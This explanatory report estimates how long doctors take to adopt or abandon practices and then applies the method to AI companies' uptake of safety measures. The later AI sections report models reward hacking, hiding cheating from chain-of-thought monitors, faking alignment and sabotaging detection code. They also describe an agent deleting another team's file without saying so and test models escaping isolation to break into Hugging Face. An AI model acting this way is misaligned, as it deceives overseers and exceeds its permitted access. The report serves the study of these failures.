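In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more heart attack patients died on encainide and flecainide than on placebo. Both drugs suppress extra heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death after a heart attack, so doctors had reasoned that the drugs would save lives.

The result was hard for doctors to see in their own patients. A doctor could watch the extra beats disappear from a patient's heart trace and blame the disease if the patient later died, as doctors who bled people with pneumonia had done.

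The trial gives a clear start date for a de-adoption lag, but finding the end date would require prescription counts from before and after 1989. Without them, the case is good evidence of how treatment based on a sensible theory can kill people, but it doesn't show how quickly doctors stop using a treatment after a trial rejects it.

### Whether stopping is slower than starting

Niven and colleagues' American figures suggest that doctors are slower to stop a practice than to adopt one, since tight blood sugar control spread after one trial supported it and did not recede after another rejected it. The case of hormone therapy suggests that stopping is faster.

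| Practice | How use rose | What happened after the reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tight blood-sugar control, American units | From 17 to perhaps 28 percent of patients in seven years | No fall in almost four years |
| Hormone therapy, American prescriptions | From 58 to 90 million a year in four years | Down to a rate of about 57 million a year within roughly a year |
| Knee arthroscopy, Finland | Still rising when the trial appeared | Rose for four more years, then fell |

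The speed at which doctors adopted new treatments varied just as much. Dexamethasone took weeks to spread, while steroids before premature birth took more than twenty years. Stopping therefore looks faster than starting if we compare hormones with the steroids for premature birth, but slower if we compare arthroscopy with dexamethasone.

A fair test would choose the cases in advance, as the English study of nine surgical trials did. Most of those trials, however, had results that called for replacing one treatment with another, so surgeons stopped one and started the other at the same time. A researcher could instead draw reversals at random from the list of 396, draw an equal number of successful new treatments from the same journals and years, and measure how long the use of each took to move halfway to its final level. Few researchers have studied how to keep an abandoned practice from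 coming back, and only 2 of the 109 publications in Niven and colleagues' review of de-adoption discuss it.

How quickly a practice stops seems to depend less on a general reluctance to stop than on who can end it and whether they want to. A woman could stop hormone therapy by not taking the next pill, and newspapers had reported why she might want to. A patient in intensive care cannot refuse an insulin target, and the staff follow a protocol that a committee has to change. An arthroscopy patient can refuse, but often arrives in pain and hoping for an operation. This is a guess from a few cases, but it agrees with the review's finding that practices were most likely to disappear when somebody actively worked to remove them.

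### The case for waiting

The Belgian trial shows that adopting a finding too soon can harm patients. Hospitals adopted tight control to save lives, but NICE-SUGAR implies about 30 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated this way. Ordinary hospitals may have done less harm, since few pursued the target as strictly as the trial did. According to ACP (2015), a digest from the American College of Physicians, Niven and colleagues concluded that doctors should look for confirmatory research before implementing something new.

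Waiting costs lives too if the first result is right. Suppose that a finding has probability p of being correct, that a second trial will report in t years, and that doctors will need another s years to stop if it contradicts the first. Let B be the lives saved in each year of use if the finding is correct and H the lives lost if it is wrong. Adopting at once is better than waiting when

pBt > (1 − p)H(t + s).

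Doctors need better evidence before starting a practice that is hard to stop. If the possible benefit and harm are equal, they should adopt it at once only when p, the probability that it helps, is greater than (t + s)/(2t + s), where t is the time until a second trial and s is the time they take to stop if that trial rejects the practice. If they could stop immediately, any probability above one half would be enough. The two blood-sugar trials were a little over seven years apart, and American use had not fallen almost four years after the second. With those numbers, doctors in 2001 should have been at least 60 percent sure of the Leuven result before acting on it.

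The sum leaves out another benefit of waiting. NICE-SUGAR could compare tight control with ordinary care because many hospitals had not adopted tight control. If every unit had followed the critical care organisations in 2001, recruiting a comparison group would have been much harder, and the harm might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Doctors sometimes have good reason to act on a single trial. The dexamethasone result came from a large trial across many hospitals, and each week of delay during the pandemic would have led to more deaths, so doctors had good reason to change treatment immediately. They had good reason to test the Leuven result further before acting on it, because it came from one unit and contradicted what they believed about high blood sugar.

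## From a set of cases to a forecast

A forecaster has to compare the medical cases to get a base rate from them. The table uses the most defensible start date for each case and counts giving up a practice as adoption. The last column shows whether a case was included because of its speed of adoption, since a case that became famous for its delay can't show how common long delays are.

| Practice | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years | Picked for its speed? |
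| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand disinfection in maternity wards | Semmelweis's 21 months of results, 1849 | Austrian decree, 1878 | 29 | Yes, as slow |
| Moist dressings for shallow wounds | Pig and human experiments, 1963 | Half of such wounds (no suitable product until 1982) | more than 19 | Yes, as slow |
| Steroids before premature birth | First trial, 1972 | Half of eligible women (not by 1994) | more than 22 | Yes, as slow |
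| Clot-dissolving drugs | GISSI trial, 1986 | Half of British consultants (by early 1989) | at most 3 | Yes, as slow |
| Antibiotics for ulcers | Trial, 1988 | American panel's recommendation, 1994 | 6 | Yes, as slow |
| Dexamethasone for COVID-19 | Trial result, June 2020 | Half of British patients on oxygen | about 0.1 | Yes, as fast |
| Immediate HIV treatment | Studies, 2015–16 | Most patients in the hardest-hit parts of Africa, 2018 | at most 3 | Yes, as fast |
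| Mammography | Trial, 1971 | Half of eligible women, 1992 | 21 | No |
| Advice to quit smoking | Study, 1979 | Half of smokers, by 1992 | at most 13 | No |
| Bowel cancer screening | Trial, 1993 | Half of eligible people, 2008 | 15 | No |
| HPV test | Study, 1999 | Half of eligible women, 2013 | 14 | No |
| HPV vaccination | Trial, 2002 | Half of adolescents, 2016 | 14 | No |
| Nasal feeding tube after a stroke | Trial, 2005 | Use of the abdominal tube begins to fall, 2013 | 8 | No |
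| Aorta repair from inside the artery | First results, 2004 | Trend turns upward, 2006 | 2 | No |
| Bleeding for pneumonia (stopped) | Dietl's book, 1849 | Rare in Edinburgh, about 1855 | 6 | Yes, as slow |
| Combined hormone pill (stopped) | Trial, July 2002 | Half of former use, 2003 | at most 1 | Yes, as fast |
| Tight blood-sugar control, American units (stopped) | NICE-SUGAR trial, March 2009 | Halfway back to the earlier level (not by the end of 2012) | more than 3.5 | Unclear |
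| Knee arthroscopy, Finland (stopped) | Trial, July 2002 | Half of former use (still rising until 2006) | more than 4 | Yes, as slow |

### Why the average would mislead

The lags end at different events, so an average of the column would mix several quantities. The ulcer lag ends with a recommendation and the handwashing lag with a law. The aorta lag ends in 2006, the year in which Schmidtke and colleagues' statistical test places the upturn, but a trend can turn years before half of patients get the new treatment.

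Seven of the eighteen cases are in the table because people remember them as slow. Semmelweis is famous because doctors resisted him, while treatments that doctors adopted in four years rarely get popular histories. Three other cases are there because they were fast. They make the set more varied but no more representative, since the balance between slow and fast cases still depends on what the compiler happened to have read. The five cancer practices have a different problem, because Khan and colleagues included only practices that had reached half of the people eligible.

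The nine English surgical trials are the best protection against this, because the researchers chose them without regard to what happened next. They found that practice had begun to move in the right direction within two years of the results in four of the nine cases (44 percent), and in three of those four it was moving before publication. With so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 79 percent. Practice beginning to move is also a much weaker standard than a change reaching half of patients.

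The usual histories leave out findings that doctors ignored and that later proved wrong. By 1990, seven trials taken together showed that magnesium substantially reduced deaths after a heart attack. In 1993, an updated analysis called it "effective, safe, simple and inexpensive" and urged doctors to adopt it without further delay. Then ISIS-4, a very large trial, found no benefit, as *Misleading meta-analysis* recounts. The article contrasts magnesium with clot-dissolving drugs, for which the pooled evidence was already strong by 1977 and which two very large trials later confirmed. A cardiologist who waited for a large trial before using either treatment would have been late to adopt clot-dissolving drugs but right to hold off on magnesium. Only the clot-dissolving drugs appear in lists of slow adoption, though a list compiled in 1993 might well have included both.

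Tight blood-sugar control could also have been on such a list. In 2008, the Australian and New Zealand units that Kaukonen and colleagues studied still had not adopted it. That looked like a seven-year delay until the following year, when it began to look like good judgement.

Forecasters don't yet know whether a new finding is right, so leaving wrong findings out of the set of cases makes adoption look faster than it is. Suppose that correct findings have a 40 percent chance of adoption within some period, that a quarter of findings are wrong, and that doctors never adopt the wrong ones. A new finding then has a 30 percent chance of adoption. Picking cases for their delay makes adoption look slower than it is, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

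### Counting the unfinished cases

Four of the lags in the table are only minimums. Dropping these censored cases removes some of the slowest ones and shortens the estimated lag. Treating each minimum as the final lag also shortens the estimate.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, avoids both mistakes by using each unfinished case for as long as somebody observed it. At every lag where a case finishes, the forecaster counts the cases still waiting just before that point and works out what share of them remain afterwards. Multiplying these shares together gives the share of all cases still waiting at time t:

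S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every lag up to t at which a case finishes,

where n is the number still waiting and under observation just before that lag, and d is the number that finish at it.

Fourteen of the eighteen cases end at roughly the same point, when a new practice had reached half of eligible patients or practitioners, or an old one had fallen to half its former use. The calculation below treats "at most 3" as exactly 3, and counts bleeding in Edinburgh as having reached that point after six years.

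| Lag in years | Cases still waiting | Cases that reach half | Share still waiting afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 14 | 1 | 93% |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 71% |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 63% |
| 13 | 7 | 1 | 54% |
| 14 | 6 | 2 | 36% |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 27% |
| 21 | 2 | 1 | 13% |

The number of cases still awaiting adoption drops from ten after year 3 to eight just before year 6, because observation of tight blood-sugar control and knee arthroscopy ends before adoption. Observation of moist dressings also ends before adoption, at 19 years. The share of cases still awaiting adoption falls below half at 14 years, so the median lag is 14 years. The median is 9.5 years for the ten finished cases alone, and also for the full set if the minimum lags for unfinished cases are treated as final.

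The median of 14 years depends heavily on which cases are included. Without the five cancer practices it drops to 6 years, the lag for bloodletting in 1850s Edinburgh. Adding the seven other procedures behind the 17-year figure, with their upper limits treated as exact lags and their lower limits as censored cases, raises the median to 15 years. The long estimate therefore comes mostly from screening, vaccination and check-ups.

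The method also assumes that the unfinished cases would have gone on like the others still waiting. This is doubtful for steroids before birth, where the last figure comes from 1994, the year an expert panel urged doctors to use them. It's false for laser treatment of varicose veins, because heating the vein with radio waves overtook it. Statisticians call this a competing event because it removes the chance of the event they are timing. Alper and colleagues included a marker for censored (unfinished) cases and competing events in their method for timing how long trials take to reach guidelines. Their first study won't need the marker because they chose only trials that guidelines had already used, but they warn that future studies without this restriction will need it.

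### From a median to a probability

A median lag of m years can be converted into the probability of adoption within t years with

P = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

The formula assumes a constant rate of adoption, so a practice still waiting has the same chance of being adopted next month whether it has waited one year or twenty. The share of practices still waiting therefore halves every m years. A median of 16 years gives a yearly chance of adoption of about 4 percent, and a median of 3 years gives about 21 percent.

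A forecaster looking two years ahead can usefully try medians of 16 years, three years and half a year. The 16-year median lies between the measured lag for the cancer practices and the often-quoted 17 years. Three years is about how long British consultants took to accept clot-dissolving drugs after GISSI. Half a year suits a change almost as fast as those for dexamethasone and the combined hormone pill. The formula gives a probability of about 8 percent for the 16-year median, 37 percent for the three-year median and 94 percent for the half-year median. A forecaster with no idea which median applies could weight them equally and get 46 percent.

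| Weight on 16 years | Weight on 3 years | Weight on half a year | Chance within two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | One third | One third | 46% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

The weights matter more than the formula, and equal weights are also a choice. Evidence about the finding can improve them. Thomson and colleagues note that adoption is more likely to be fast when a practice carries little risk, has strong evidence behind it and reaches organisations that are ready for it. For a finding that meets these conditions, the short medians deserve more weight.

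A forecaster has to average the probabilities rather than the lags. The three medians average 6.5 years, and putting 6.5 into the formula gives 19 percent, whereas averaging the three probabilities gives 46 percent. The 16-year median accounts for most of the average lag, but it doesn't make the finding less likely to be one of those adopted quickly.

When several medians are combined, the overall adoption rate falls over time instead of staying constant. If two years pass without adoption, the finding is probably not one of the fast ones. Starting from equal weights, the weight on the half-year median falls from 33 to 4 percent, and the weight on the 16-year median rises to 57 percent. The chance of adoption in the next two years is then 23 percent, half the chance for the first two years.

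The constant rate probably overstates early adoption as well. The formula is the Bass model without imitation, so uptake grows fastest on the first day, whereas most practices follow an S-curve. A logistic curve that starts at 1 percent and reaches half after 16 years is at only 2 percent after two years, compared with 8 percent from the formula. If it reaches half after three years, it is at 18 percent after two years instead of 37. The S-curve is higher than the formula only after the midpoint, so with a median of half a year it is near 100 percent by year two. Weighting the three medians equally then gives 40 percent instead of 46.

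### One organisation or a whole profession

Half of the practices had reached half use within 14 years. Putting this median into the formula gives the chance that the next practice will reach half use across a profession by year t. To estimate the chance that a particular hospital will have adopted the practice by then, a forecaster needs to know when individual hospitals adopted past practices.

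The difference is large when there are few adopters. Suppose five hospitals each have a 37 percent chance of adopting a practice within two years and decide independently. The chance that at least one adopts it is 90 percent. The chance that a majority do is 27 percent, and the chance that all five do is below 1 percent. If the hospitals always copied one another, all three chances would be 37 percent. Real hospitals fall in between, because they read the same trials and answer to the same regulators.

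One hospital can also be a poor guide to the rest. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* followed 1,150 admissions for septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection, at Guy's and St Thomas' in London from 2005 to 2013. The patients' average blood sugar rose gradually between the second Belgian trial and NICE-SUGAR, so the hospital seems to have been moving away from tight control while American units were still adopting it. The hospital had been an early adopter of an international campaign to improve sepsis care, and its staff were recording their own compliance. A forecaster who treated it as typical would expect intensive care units to respond much faster than they did.

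### What forecasters know about reference classes

Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called reference-class forecasting. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, observed that people who predict how long a project will take think about its particular steps and neglect how long such projects usually last. Each possible delay looks unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen may be high. They recommended starting from the distribution of outcomes in a reference class and moving away from its average only as far as the forecaster's record justifies:

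forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average),

where r is the correlation between the forecaster's past predictions and the outcomes. If no record exists, a rough substitute for r is 2p − 1, where p is how often the forecaster could correctly say which of two cases would come out higher.

Suppose a surgeon expects a new finding to reach half of patients in two years, and could pick the faster of two findings 65 percent of the time. Then r is about 0.3. The average can't be calculated because some cases are unfinished, so we use the median of 14 years instead. The corrected forecast is 14 + 0.3 × (2 − 14), or a little over ten years. Under Kahneman and Tversky's assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for the whole class is multiplied by √(1 − r²), so the surgeon's knowledge makes it only 5 percent narrower. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion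 and had not tested it systematically.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, applied the idea to their budgets in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Past rail projects, for example, imply that planners should add 40 percent to a cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68 percent to cut the risk of an overrun to one in ten.

*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 papers on the method. Most comparisons favoured it, including one that used 420 public buildings in Turkey. But a study that followed one large Danish public project found no improvement, and a study of hydropower dams found that the method led planners to reject good projects along with bad ones. Another comparison found that it beat other methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Close matches are hard to find because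 each extra feature the cases must share makes the class smaller. One remedy is to keep a broad class and give more weight to the most similar cases, as the three medians above allow.

Eighteen medical cases make a much weaker reference class than several hundred buildings. Every building has a budget and a final cost, so researchers can measure all the overruns the same way. Few buildings are in the record because their overruns were famous. Cantarelli and colleagues also cite a 2017 review that found no statistically validated tests of the method outside engineering.

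Even with perfect records, a forecaster would have to choose which past cases to use for comparison. In 1988, antibiotics for ulcers were cheap drugs that a single doctor could prescribe, like dexamethasone, which took weeks to be adopted. They also contradicted the textbooks, as hand disinfection had, and that took decades. Their main support was one small trial, as with steroids before birth, which took more than 22 years. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it arises under every major interpretation of probability. Calling the forecast a personal degree of belief doesn't avoid the problem because, as *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues, somebody still has to decide which facts should constrain that belief.

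According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A forecaster who gave each of 100 new trials a 30 percent chance of changing practice could check whether about 30 of them did, and adjust. A forecaster with only one finding could not make this check.

For a single finding, the medical cases support a probability of adoption within two years of anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent, depending on the weights. A forecast of 2 or 95 percent needs strong evidence about the particular finding, such as that nobody can buy the treatment yet or that a guideline changed on the day of the result.

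## How quickly AI companies have adopted safety methods

The dates when AI companies adopted safety methods have to come from the companies' research papers, written policies and system cards (documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards). No national survey tracks the use of these methods the way surveys track mammograms.

The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). Adoption time starts when the main finding or first example appears. As in most of the medical cases, it ends when half of the possible adopters use the practice, which here means when the third of the five companies adopts it. Numbers in brackets are years from the start.

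| Practice | Clock starts | First company | Second company | Third company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on human preferences | Paper, June 2017 | OpenAI, January 2022 (4.6) | Anthropic, March 2023 (5.8) | By July 2023 (at most 6.1) |
| More training data for a model's size (not a safety method) | Paper, March 2022 | DeepMind, March 2022 (0) | Meta, February 2023 (0.9) | Unknown |
| Written policy on severe risks | First policy, September 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 (0) | OpenAI, December 2023 (0.2) | Google DeepMind, May 2024 (0.7) |
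| No penalties for visible reasoning | Paper, March 2025 | OpenAI, September 2024 (−0.5) | Anthropic, by October 2025 (0.6) | Unknown |
| Permission to cheat during training | Papers, October 2025 | Anthropic, by November 2025 (0.1) | Unknown | Unknown |

The unknown dates, unlike the censored cases in medicine, don't establish even a minimum lag. In 1994 researchers knew that most American women at risk of early delivery were not getting steroids, so they could record one. But an AI company that says nothing about a method may have adopted it the day it appeared or never tried it.

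### Training on human preferences

People often can't write down a goal precisely enough for a machine to pursue it safely. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way around this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. A model learned to predict the answers, and the robot then trained to score well on those predictions. It learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code, from about 900 comparisons.

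OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its customers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and Meta described the same kind of training for Llama 2 that July.

Six years overstates this delay, because in 2017 none of these companies had a general-purpose language model to sell. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers only in June 2020. Surgeons in 1962 also could not order a hydrocolloid dressing. A better starting point is September 2020, when researchers at OpenAI reported that people preferred summaries from a model trained on human preferences to summaries written by humans. The first product to use the method came about 17 months after that, and the third company adopted it after a little under three years.

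The companies also had a commercial reason to adopt preference training quickly. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The trained models also gave about a quarter fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. A company that didn't care about toxicity would still have wanted the method, so the method's spread is poor evidence of how fast companies adopt something that only makes models safer.

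### A finding about model size

The Chinchilla finding had no safety motive. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had concluded that a company with more computing power should spend most of it on making its models bigger. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported, after training more than 400 models, that size and training data should grow together, with about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each parameter. By that standard, the largest models of the day were far too big for their data.

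Hoffmann's team tested the rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much data, and it did better on most tests.

| Model | Company and date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
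| Chinchilla | DeepMind, March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| OPT | Meta, May 2022 | 175 billion | 180 billion | 1.0 |
| LLaMA (largest) | Meta, February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Meta, April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

Meta adopted the Chinchilla paper's finding within a year. Meta released OPT after the paper came out but had trained it before, so OPT is not evidence that Meta resisted the finding. A company can't apply a finding about training until its next large training run.

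OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic has not published the sizes of its Claude models, so it is unclear whether they changed before or after Meta. By 2024 Meta was training small models on far more data than the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. A researcher who defined adoption as following that ratio would record Meta as having given up the practice, even though it had gone further in the same direction.

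### Written safety policies

In a frontier safety policy, a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, such as helping with biological weapons, and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI described the policy it was developing in a statement of 26 October 2023, recorded in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, and published a first version in December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

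Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more signed afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published policies by March 2025, or 60 percent of the signatories. Meta and xAI published theirs just before the deadline. xAI's was a draft, which it finished in August.

The third company adopted a safety policy eight months after the first, which is fast. But nobody had shown, in a landmark trial or otherwise, that these policies prevent harm, so the eight months are counted from the first company's decision to write one rather than from the publication of evidence. It also takes a company much less effort to write a policy than to follow it.

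Publication has since become a legal matter. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements the act will affect AI governance around the world. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices line up with the California act and the European Union's code of practice.

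The first real tests of compliance came when models reached the thresholds in the policies. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 20 months after it had first described them, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent that July. Companies were late to keep other promises. For example, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it three weeks later.

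### Promises to the White House

The most systematic check on such promises covers eight earlier voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including testing by outsiders and protection against theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each one.

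The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Meta 67. xAI had not signed. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, but it had signed about a year after the first group.

Uptake varied even more between indicators. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a formal arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

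Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 percent in their abstract but 22.9 percent in their results. The company scores support the lower figure. Of the 16 companies, eleven met none of the three indicators, three met two, and the remaining two must have met one each. That makes 8 out of a possible 48, or 17 percent.

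The researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a zero may just mean that a company keeps its security arrangements private. Some high scores are uninformative too. The average for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent, largely because companies with no models that generate them got the points automatically.

The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. The two extra months can't explain much of that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

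The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on a wider range of safety practices in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, its reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The ranking is similar to the White House one, partly because both rely heavily on what companies disclose.

### Punishing a model's visible reasoning

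Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making a program quit before its tests could run. They had a second model watch for two of these tricks. It caught 95 percent of instances when it could read the reasoning and 60 percent when it could see only the actions.

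Baker's team also tried the seemingly natural next step of penalising the model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. The model cheated less at first, but with enough training it learned to cheat without mentioning it, and the monitor could no longer detect the plan. The researchers advised companies not to apply strong training pressure to the reasoning, even though this leaves some objectionable thoughts visible.

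The result was less surprising to OpenAI than to some other readers. Six months earlier, OpenAI had announced with its first reasoning model that it would not train the model's reasoning to follow company policy or please users, because it wanted to be able to monitor that reasoning. The experiment therefore supported what OpenAI was already doing, much as several of the English surgical trials supported a change that surgeons had already begun.

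Anthropic took longer to settle the question. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had its chain of thought (CoT) exposed to the training signal. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company seems not to have decided then whether it wanted to avoid this. Anthropic had clarified its position for newer models by October, about seven months after the OpenAI paper. In late 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had still not said publicly whether they trained against their models' chain of thought, and no statement from Meta is known.

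Both companies accidentally broke the rule after adopting it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, lists two technical errors at Anthropic that occurred after the policy was clear. The first exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than one training sample in 10,000. The second exposed reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed.

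The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of what the training system used to assign rewards. If 8 percent of samples have the fault, the chance that none of the 100 has it is about 1 in 4,000. For the smaller error, the same check would miss it at least 99 times out of 100. Redwood estimates, speculatively by its own account, that a reliable process to catch faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

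In that same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then found, after building a tool that scans its training runs, that it had made a similar mistake. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward) covers several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reports no clear loss in how well the models' reasoning can be monitored, and OpenAI is keeping its policy of trying not to grade the reasoning. Outside specialists who follow these companies closely had been unable to tell that OpenAI was breaking its own rule.

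Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts OpenAI's reassurance, and its author says the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern. The remaining concern is about effects too rare to show up in an average. A grader that saw the model's reasoning scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model had mentioned a hostile aim in one in a thousand of those episodes and lost reward each time, only 15 episodes in a million would have been affected, but over a very large training run the model might have learned to stop mentioning such aims. Nobody has evidence that this happened. The reviewer estimated a chance of around 3 percent that the training had taught the models to leave out something worrying.

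Adoption also looks different when measured by training episodes instead of companies. OpenAI followed its rule in at least 98 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, and Anthropic in about 92 percent of Mythos Preview's. Hospital staff clean their hands far less reliably. But a model keeps what it learns from the episodes that broke the rule, and can pass it on if a company trains later models on its output.

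### Permission to cheat

The second finding is more counterintuitive. AI companies reward models for passing tests, and a model sometimes passes without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. In October 2025, two groups of researchers proposed that telling a model during training that it is allowed to misbehave can make it behave better afterwards. This technique is now known as inoculation prompting.

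Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the most detailed test the following month. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training, chosen because it was possible to cheat on them. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' goals, and when asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

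The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers think a model that is rewarded for breaking rules comes to treat rule-breaking as part of its character. If the instructions allow cheating, the model breaks no rule by doing it, so it has less rule-breaking to generalise from.

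Anthropic said at the time that it had begun using the technique to train Claude, so the lag for the first company was a month or two at most. But the researchers and the people training Claude worked for the same company, so this lag is weak evidence of how quickly other companies adopt such methods, much as Semmelweis's own use of handwashing is weak evidence of how quickly other doctors adopted it.

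No other company in the table is known to have said whether it uses the technique. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed the methods the company was extending to more stages of its most capable models' training. They included better detection of unsafe behaviour, training for honesty, and reducing behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards. The list did not include permission to cheat, but a short public summary may omit some methods. Uptake among the five companies a year after the finding could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent.

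### Cheating rates in late 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

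The table combines rates from Gray Swan with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
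| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Openly available models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

Google DeepMind's models range from 8 to 63 percent, so a single rate for the company would mean little. Whatever made Neon more honest had not reached every model the company offered. Similarly, a patient's chance of getting a new treatment can depend on which hospital ward they are in.

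Where the record is incomplete, these cheating rates don't show whether a company has adopted inoculation prompting. The technique stops cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour, but in the Anthropic experiment it didn't change the cheating itself. A company could use it and still have a high rate, or get a low rate without it by fixing the tasks on which its models had learned to cheat.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers got past the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons in 5.7 percent of single attempts on Neon and 1.4 percent on Astra, a ratio of about four. For biological weapons, the ratio was about two.

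### After the July 2026 incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to have no internet connection. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's reports, the models used an internal software package service as a message board and as a route to the internet. The service became unstable on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

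| Date | Days since 5 July | What happened at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | Immediately, by OpenAI's account | Pause on research runs in which the strongest models could run code or use tools with internet access |
| 18 August | 44 | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring announced, after a two-week pause in some training |
| 20 September | 77 | A research model reaches the internet again; its most capable models' training and testing stop until 1 October |
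| 28 September | 85 | First guidelines for safety cases |
| 18 November | 136 | Full account of safeguards from training to release |

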